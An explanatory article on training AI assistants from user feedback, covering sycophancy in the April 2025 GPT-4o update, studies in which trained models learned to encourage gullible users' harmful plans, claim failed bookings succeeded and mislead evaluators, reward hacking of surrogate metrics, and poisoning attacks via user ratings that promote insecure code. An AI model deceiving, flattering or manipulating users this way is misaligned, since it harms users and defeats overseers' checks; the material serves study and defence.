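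The agent then makes new attempts, and the stronger model looks for the earliest faulty step in each. It replaces only that step, and the agent continues from there. If the agent makes another mistake, the process repeats. A failed attempt and its repaired version form a pair with rewards of 0 and 1, so GRPO has a difference in reward to learn from. For the shop, this could mean replacing the one command that overwrote the old payment settings and letting the assistant finish the move.

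Liu, He and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, in which one invented user gives the agent related tasks over four days. Agents trained overnight for three days. The score multiplies task completion, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences, so an agent that gets 80% on each scores 51% overall.

| Agent | Best rival method | Sleep-Time Training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.8 | 40.8 |
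| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.0 | 21.0 |

The 4B model scored 24.3 with only the imitation stage and 23.7 with only reinforcement learning, so the gain depended on combining them. The final agent scored 39.3 when the requests gave no hint of the user's preferences, almost as high as when they stated a preference, so it had apparently learned the preferences from earlier requests.

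The other methods also used GPT-5.6-Luna, but only to judge attempts or manage notes. Sleep-Time Training was the only one that used it to write the correct actions, so some of the gain probably comes from learning from a stronger model. A company whose agent is already the strongest model available would have no stronger model to write those actions.

GPT-5.6-Luna compares each attempt with the request to judge whether it succeeded, and the training uses no feedback from the user. The method can therefore be used when users never respond, but nothing corrects the judge's mistakes about what the shop owner wanted. The services were also mock-ups that the system could reset at any time. Training took 12 to 21 GPU-hours a day for a single user with 20 tasks. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $25 to $42 a day, which only a valuable customer would justify.

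### Lessons in memory instead of weights

Recording what went wrong in text takes far fewer resources than updating the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this approach in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. In their experiment, an agent handled requests from simulated bank customers under rules spread across about 700 documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule for handling similar situations, and it could search its own rules later. It attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, with the customer's wording varying.

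In one condition, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives the average success rate over the four attempts.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory with verdicts only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Memory with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

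Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. After a failure, a verdict rules out only one course of action, so if the bank offers twenty, nineteen remain. However, tasks solved with verdicts stayed solved on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for corrections. Corrections also take more work to provide, because somebody has to work out the right answer first.

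The lessons stored in memory helped with repeated tasks but hardly at all with new ones. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on a different rule.

DEAL tests models on new tasks that call for related skills. The two memory methods raised the small Gemma model's score on its research tasks from 21.3 to only 24.9 and 26.9. One obstacle was that small models rarely opened their notes. Qwen3.5-9B opened the available instructions in fewer than 1% of cases, whereas the larger GLM-5.2 did so in up to 80%. When both had the same instructions, GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4 and Qwen 63.0 on the tasks that both completed. Having notes raised GLM-5.2's score from 81.1 to 87.5, but Qwen's only from 56.0 to 57.1.

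Memory can therefore replace weight updates when the missing knowledge fits in a one-sentence note, the situation is recognisable when it returns, and the model can look up the note and follow it. "This shop applies discount codes before tax" meets all three conditions, and the company can correct it in seconds. Knowing when to pause a long migration for testing is harder to write down, and a habit that would help thousands of customers is worth training into the model.

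Frontier models still fail many assignments even when they keep notes from earlier ones. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, kept its notes between assignments and completed 47.7% of the assignments. Across 17 systems, detailed feedback and one chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. None of these systems updated its weights, so the results do not show whether training would have done better.

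### Simulated users

Simulated users remove the shortage of feedback, since a model that plays the user can reply at any time and to any number of attempts. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses them to give each reply its own reward, since a single reward for the whole conversation cannot isolate one reply's effect. The system simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a given reply, scores each complete conversation, and averages the scores. Suppose the assistant patches the checkout immediately and three simulated conversations end with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If it first asks which purchases are affected, they end with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.4 for patching immediately and 0.7 for asking first, so training favours asking.

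When 201 people wrote documents with the trained assistant, they were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than with the comparison model. These results do not establish that the documents were better.

Simulated users tend to be too easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same roles to 31 language models. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. It wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also volunteered details that people left out. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

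People's judgments of success often differed from the results of the benchmark's automatic check. People considered the task done in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and only partly done or not done in 33% of those it marked as passed. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, which accepts only one final state of the database. But the customers could not see the database, so some of them may have believed that an incorrect booking was correct.

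Training against an unrealistic simulated user can produce a large gain that disappears with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One was a model told to act like a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on users' messages in WildChat. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

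| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's training score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. This is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM's success, which also came from training with a role-playing model. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Suh and colleagues found that using a larger user model helped when the model was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing.

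Fine-tuning on real conversations does not always help. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, four models specialised in imitating people were among the less realistic simulated customers, partly because they could not keep to a complicated role. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained assistants in coding or mathematics, where success depends more on solving the problem than on interacting with the user.

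Like Meta's model of Love reactions, a simulator can be good enough for comparing assistants that were not trained against it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about simulated users as a cheap substitute for people in evaluation.

### Predicting a late result from early measures

When the real result takes months to arrive, a company can predict it from what it sees in the first days. Economists have a method for this, which *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applies to a job-training programme in California. From people's employment in the first six quarters, the method could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using the full nine years of data.

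The surrogate index is the long-term result that past data would lead one to expect:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\,]$$

*Y* is the long-term result, such as whether the shop goes six months without a payment error. *S* is the set of early measures, such as whether the code survives a week and whether the owner complains. *X* is what the company knew beforehand, such as the size of the shop. The company estimates μ from past jobs whose long-term results it knows, then averages it separately over jobs done by the old and new versions of the assistant. The difference between the two averages is the predicted long-term effect of the new version.

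This is valid under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. First, no hidden factor influences both which version a customer gets and how the job turns out, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures capture the version's entire effect on the long-term result, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the relation between early measures and long-term results is the same in the old and new data.

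Training against the index can make the last two assumptions false. In the invented example below, old jobs succeeded in the long run 90% of the time if the owner kept the code without complaint, 60% if the owner kept it but complained, and 20% if the owner deleted it.

| Version | Kept, no complaint | Kept, complaint | Deleted | Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
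| Fixes more errors | 70% | 15% | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| Hides more errors | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 68% |

The version that hides errors gets the highest prediction because owners keep its code and don't complain. But some of that code fails later, so only 75% of the jobs in its largest group succeed, not 90%. Surrogacy no longer holds because two jobs with the same early measures now have different chances of success, depending on which version did them. A model trained to raise the index would get more reward for hiding errors than for fixing them.

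The index can mislead even without such training. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden cause of both early and late behaviour can make a change look good in the short run even though it lowers retention in the long run. Adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because together they capture more of the change's effects. But a model in training can also learn to raise each added measure directly.

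Optimising the index has worked where the choices were limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen using only one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while the one chosen with the index did better. But a targeting policy can only pick customers, whereas a language model can change how well a quiet week after a patch predicts the final result. The company training the model therefore has to track a random sample of each new version's jobs to the end, and re-estimate the index whenever the real results fall short of the prediction.

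## When users reward flattery or manipulation

An assistant can win approval by hiding its errors, and also by telling users what they want to hear. Suppose the shop owner asks whether to launch the new payment page tonight, untested, and clearly hopes for a yes. The model could praise the owner's boldness or recommend a trial purchase first. If owners click thumbs-up more often on the praise, training makes praise more probable, which harms the people who clicked. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put flattering or agreeing with users ahead of the truth or their interests. Manipulation goes further by changing what users believe or do in ways that raise the model's reward.

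### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI describes most fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains such updates on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

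The candidate did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Because its launch checks included no sycophancy test, OpenAI had only impressions to weigh against the good test results, and it decided to launch the model.

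The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

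After OpenAI added the thumbs reward, its tests looked good, but the released model was noticeably more sycophantic. The cause is less certain. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that it believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account compares the update with a version that lacked only the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

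Changes to the reward that are harmless alone can do damage together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.20 more than a flattering one, and three additions each give the flattering answer 0.08 more than the candid one. With any one addition, the candid answer still leads by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

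### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It also planned to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let users choose among several personalities. Its second statement dealt mainly with releases:

- Sycophancy tests join the launch checks.
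- Deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Expert testers' spot checks count for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI improves its offline tests and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

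Most of these changes help OpenAI catch a flattering model before release. The promise about long-term satisfaction addresses the likely cause, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure that satisfaction. Daily return visits would be a poor measure, since the flattering version had already scored better on them.

The rollback didn't end the problem either. It restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too "sycophant-y". GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold.

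Little is public about how OpenAI has used user signals since then, apart from training GPT-5's router. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a business target, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trains on it. But choosing between candidate models by daily use would still favour flattery if flattery brings people back.

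### Simulated users who could be manipulated

GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that the public noticed it within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models whose harmful behaviour most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. Other language models played the users in four environments and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which can learn from good and bad examples that aren't paired. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped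 rising.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives better ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
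| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, except in some cases of action advice, but it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

In these first runs, every user gave feedback that the model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot with users who were independent, with notes in the model's context describing each user. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

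In one matched pair from a model trained with 10% gullible users, a man three days off methamphetamine asks whether to take a little to get through the working week. The model tells him to take it when the notes describe him as dependent on its guidance, but warns him against a relapse when they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The selection of examples may help explain why 2% was enough. Only the top 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so if gullible users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of these examples. The model could also identify gullible users from notes that didn't mention gullibility. When the notes differed only in whether users liked red or blue, it used the colour to tell the two groups apart. When the model had no such clue at the start, it had to find out by talking to users, and it behaved harmfully in 75%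 of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

### Why filtering and safety training fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing public safety data into the training. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, even when these data made up as much as 75% of the examples. Scores on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity did improve, so the model looked safer than it was. The harmful behaviour probably persisted because the safety data had no examples of gullible users with notes in the context, and so did not contradict what the model had learned about that group.

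They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge missed much of this subtler steering, although its input included the failed tool calls and an instruction that hiding errors was deceptive.

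In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the steering, but learning from borderline conversations is harder to prevent, because whatever threshold the company sets, the best-rated conversations that pass may be the ones closest to it.

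Williams and colleagues show that this can happen but don't claim to know how often it would. They chose situations in which they expected trouble. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users rated every conversation, whereas real users rate few. Sparse ratings would slow the learning but not necessarily prevent it. If a service had 100 million conversations a day and users rated 1% of them, a group making up 2% of users would still supply about 20,000 ratings a day. The more important assumptions are that some people reliably reward harmful encouragement, which the GPT-4o update makes more believable, and that a model can recognise those people, which is plausible if the chatbot remembers its users.

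The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer frontier models. Those models might identify vulnerable users more easily, but their safety training might be harder to undo.

### Whether people prefer advice that harms them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the preferences of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

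People who talked to the affirming chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. The flattering version of GPT-4o had also done better on approval and return visits. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

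It is harder to establish that the affirmed participants were worse off. Nobody could check who had been right in their conflicts, and someone who was right may have nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using conflicts where online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and their effects were larger. But all three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange or conversation, among people in the United States. None had a neutral condition, so some of the difference may have arisen because disapproval made people more apologetic.

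Competition between companies could strengthen the incentive to flatter, because users may leave an honest assistant for a more agreeable one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. Their audiences are simulated, which is also the main limitation of the work by Williams and colleagues.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

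Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots that they had set up to behave differently. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model more misleading without anyone intending it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, and earned more when they judged correctly. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

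| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The share of programming errors that people detected (*d* in the earlier formula for acceptance) fell from about 70% to 52%. The trained model wrote harder-to-read code, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence.

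Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, their answers became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The study tested only models with about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but chatbot users often spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

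### Paid raters also reward flattery

Replacing user ratings with those of paid raters might not solve a company's problem, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators were paid and experienced. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored convincingly written sycophantic answers above accurate ones.

Much of the flattery may arise before models are trained on anyone's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After learning to imitate example answers but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

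This is good evidence that removing ratings would leave much of the flattery in place. It is weaker evidence about live user feedback, because Yang and colleagues studied fixed public training recipes. The GPT-4o update shows that an assistant can still become much more flattering from one release to the next.

Training on user feedback can also teach a model to exploit the weaknesses of individual users, a risk that paid ratings mostly avoid. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. With users, it may have a history of conversations, so it can learn to flatter one person about their code and another about their marriage.

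### Judging after the consequences

A rating given before the user acts is only a prediction, and the advice itself can distort it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ask for the rating only after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome, a method they call hindsight simulation. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[\,U(s)\,],\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[\,U(s)\,]$$

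where *s* is the true state of affairs, such as what a television can really do, and *U* is how well things then go for the user. Before the outcome, the user relies on beliefs *b*, which depend on *z*, their state of mind after the conversation. An assistant can raise this value by making them too optimistic. Afterwards, the state of affairs comes from a separate simulation *P*, which does not depend on what the assistant told the user. The assistant can still influence what the user buys, but exaggeration no longer improves the result.

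Liang and colleagues tested the method on a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, but the customer did not. Training on immediate ratings from simulated customers raised their satisfaction, but the real benefit to them fell below zero. One model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one of the two ways.

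| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would therefore have missed a very large difference in how well the assistants served them.

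This task suited the method because whether the purchase was good depended on a single fact. For the coding assistant, asking users again after a week of real payments would serve a similar purpose without any simulation. Personal advice is harder to evaluate this way, because someone who was convinced by a chatbot that they were right in a quarrel may believe it just as firmly a month later. Delayed feedback can even reward manipulation. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice environment, users who had tried the harmful action enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot more highly.

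### Limiting the weight of approval

A company can also cap how much approval counts in the reward. Suppose the other rewards put a candid answer ahead of a flattering one by a margin *m*, while users' ratings put the flattering answer ahead by *g*. If ratings have weight *w*, training favours the candid answer only when

$$w<\frac{m}{g}$$

For a question about code, hidden tests might give a margin of 0.5. If *g* is 0.4, any weight below 1.25 is safe. For advice about a quarrel, where no test can establish the right answer, the margin might be only 0.04, so the weight would have to stay below 0.1 for the same *g*. These figures are invented, but they show why a single cap for all requests will be too loose for personal advice or needlessly strict for code. Even a weight of 0.1 was enough to make Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often.

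The company could therefore exclude personal conversations from training on user approval. This would remove the ratings most likely to reward flattery and make it harder for a model to learn which people are vulnerable. OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus before the update.

None of these studies tested this remedy, and it may not be enough. The model would still answer personal questions, and habits it learned on other topics can carry over to them. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings. A model that learns from programmers' ratings to praise weak code might also praise a bad decision about a marriage.

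### Testing for flattery

Separate sycophancy tests are useful whatever the reward, but one test is not enough, because a model can improve on one form of sycophancy while getting worse on another. Yang and colleagues measured the open model Tülu 3 after imitation training and again in its final version. The rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.7%, while the rate at which it echoed users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 93.5%.

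The first kind of test also has a flaw. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer beforehand. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers have also not clearly separated sycophancy from personalisation. Giving a beginner the gentler explanation they may need isn't flattery, but a beginner and an expert should get the same verdict on whether a patch works.

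The maker of the coding assistant can test for this by submitting the same faulty patch many times, changing only who wrote it, how proud they sound and what the assistant's memory contains about them. The tone of the replies may vary, but the share that report the fault should stay the same. The notes in memory should resemble those stored about real customers, because general benchmarks failed to detect the targeting of gullible users.

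The company also has to look for harm among small groups in its real traffic. A random sample of 500 users would include only about ten from a group that makes up 2% of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample of 500 would probably include none of them. Reviewers should therefore also sample users who rate nearly everything highly and those whose use rose sharply after an update, because an A/B test that measures approval and return visits would count these users as successes.

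## Protecting the feedback from attack and respecting consent

Users who reward flattery usually mean no harm, but a company that trains on user reactions must expect others to rate dishonestly on purpose. All its customers share one model, so one customer's ratings can change the answers that others receive. Without breaking into the company's systems, a thief who wants payment data could approve insecure code patches, and a speculator could approve false news about a stock.

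### False facts from one user's ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one such person could achieve. The attacker had an ordinary account and could write requests and rate the model's answers, but could not write the answers. The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of the ratings, and a public dataset stood in for honest users. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's version.

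| What the attacker approved | Choosing between two options | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that an invented animal exists | 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

False facts rarely appeared in free-form answers, even with 2,000 attack ratings. They appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings. The attack that promoted insecure code worked better. This code skipped the check that a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often, whereas a new fact had to displace what the model had already learned. This makes the result more worrying for coding assistants than for models used to look up facts.

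Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would have released the model.

### From 2,000 ratings to millions

Having many honest users may not protect a large product from attack. Mixing 100 attack ratings with 10,000 honest ones still led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of attack ratings matters more than their share, which agrees with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They attribute this to the attacker's ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while honest ratings of unrelated answers don't counter them. That is plausible for an invented animal, which nobody else asks about. On a common subject such as payment code, many honest users would be rating secure answers, and their ratings might counter the attacker's.

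A product may also train on only some of its ratings. If it trains on a random 5%, about ten of one attacker's 200 ratings would reach the model, well below the 100 at which the effect became statistically significant in the experiment. The attacker would need to submit about 2,000 ratings to get 100 through, which is a lot for one person but easy for twenty people submitting 100 each.

Other results suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the training method. With DPO, the figures for the invented animal were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a stronger attacker who supplies a tenth of the preference pairs for DPO. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs, but gave such responses to only 30% and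 7% of new requests.

Hillel and colleagues also got GPT-5 to produce the attacker's text, but they didn't train GPT-5, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. Their study therefore shows the weakness only in small open models trained on simulated feedback. On this evidence, it seems unlikely that one person could insert a false fact into a product with millions of users, but more plausible that a small organised group could make a habit such as writing insecure code more common.

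### Limiting and checking what accounts can do

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for the measures below rests on reasoning. The simplest is to limit how much one account counts. If an account has given *n* ratings on a subject, the company can weight each of them by

$$w=\min\left(1,\frac{c}{n}\right)$$

where *c* is the most that the account may count for on that subject. With *c* set to 5, the attacker's 200 ratings count as five, and regaining their full weight takes forty accounts. Requiring accounts to be paid for or several months old makes this more expensive. The limit should apply to each subject separately, because a programmer who rates 200 different patches is helping.

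The company can then look for accounts that act together. If an obscure subject normally gets three ratings a week and suddenly gets 200, the surge stands out even if it is spread across forty accounts. It is more suspicious if the requests are similar or the accounts rate nothing else. But honest users also react together, for example when an update breaks the checkout page in thousands of shops, so the company should hold such ratings for review instead of deleting them. Two hundred approvals of insecure payment code would not stand out among the many ratings of payment code, so a security scanner that checks the code itself is a better defence there.

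Trusted raters provide another comparison. Meta's best reward model for BlenderBot 3x, for example, combined their labels with filtered user ratings. A small random sample would probably miss a small attack, just as it would miss a small group of vulnerable users, so reviewers should concentrate on the kinds of answer whose reward has risen most since the last version. Paid raters can be dishonest too. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which an annotator made models write longer answers by reversing preference labels. Mixing in questions with known answers helps catch such raters.

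Before each release, the company can also ask the old and new checkpoints the same questions about facts and security, and have people review every answer that changed.

### Undoing an update

If an attack succeeds, the company needs to know which ratings went into which checkpoint. It can then restore the last clean version, much as OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o. Frequent updates make recovery harder. At Composer's pace, an attack that goes unnoticed for a week affects more than thirty later versions. Restoring the old version also discards a week of honest feedback, unless the company has kept that feedback and can retrain on it without the attacker's ratings.

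Tracing an attack to the accounts behind it can conflict with privacy. Anthropic, for example, separates ratings from the user's ID before using them. This protects the user but can prevent a company from later finding every rating that one account gave. A company could apply its limits before removing the ID and then label each account's ratings with a random code. If it stores the key to the codes separately and deletes the key after, say, 90 days, it can trace attacks during that time without keeping a permanent record of who gave each rating.

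### Which conversations providers train on

According to Begeek's French comparison *Données personnelles* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok use personal conversations for training by default, while Meta's rules differ by country. The table summarises the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

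| | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats train models | Unless the user opts out | If the user's setting allows it | While "Keep Activity" is on |
| How to stop this | Privacy portal or data controls | Privacy settings | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Chats that are always private from training, unless rated or flagged | Temporary | Incognito | Temporary |
| What a rating can release | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | Up to 24 hours of chats |
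| Business accounts | Excluded by default | Excluded by default | Other terms may apply |

Anthropic presents its training setting as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies it as opt-out because the policy allows training unless the user disables the setting. Before 2025, users had to enable it. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

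Opting out generally covers only future conversations, and a thumbs rating counts as separate permission. A shop owner who has opted out of training on ChatGPT and then clicks thumbs-down on a bad patch may make the entire conversation available for training, including any code they pasted. Anthropic tells business customers that an employee's rating can also make a chat available for training, though owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can switch ratings off. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data by default but lets them opt in to sharing it.

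### What regulators accept

Under European data protection law, a company can rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent to train on people's data, but it must weigh its purpose against their rights. Google gives this as its legal basis for improving its models with Gemini chats. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many providers already rely on this basis, although the practice is legally disputed.

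In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a position that would write this basis for AI into law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" because companies would not have to ask users first. The change is not yet law, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

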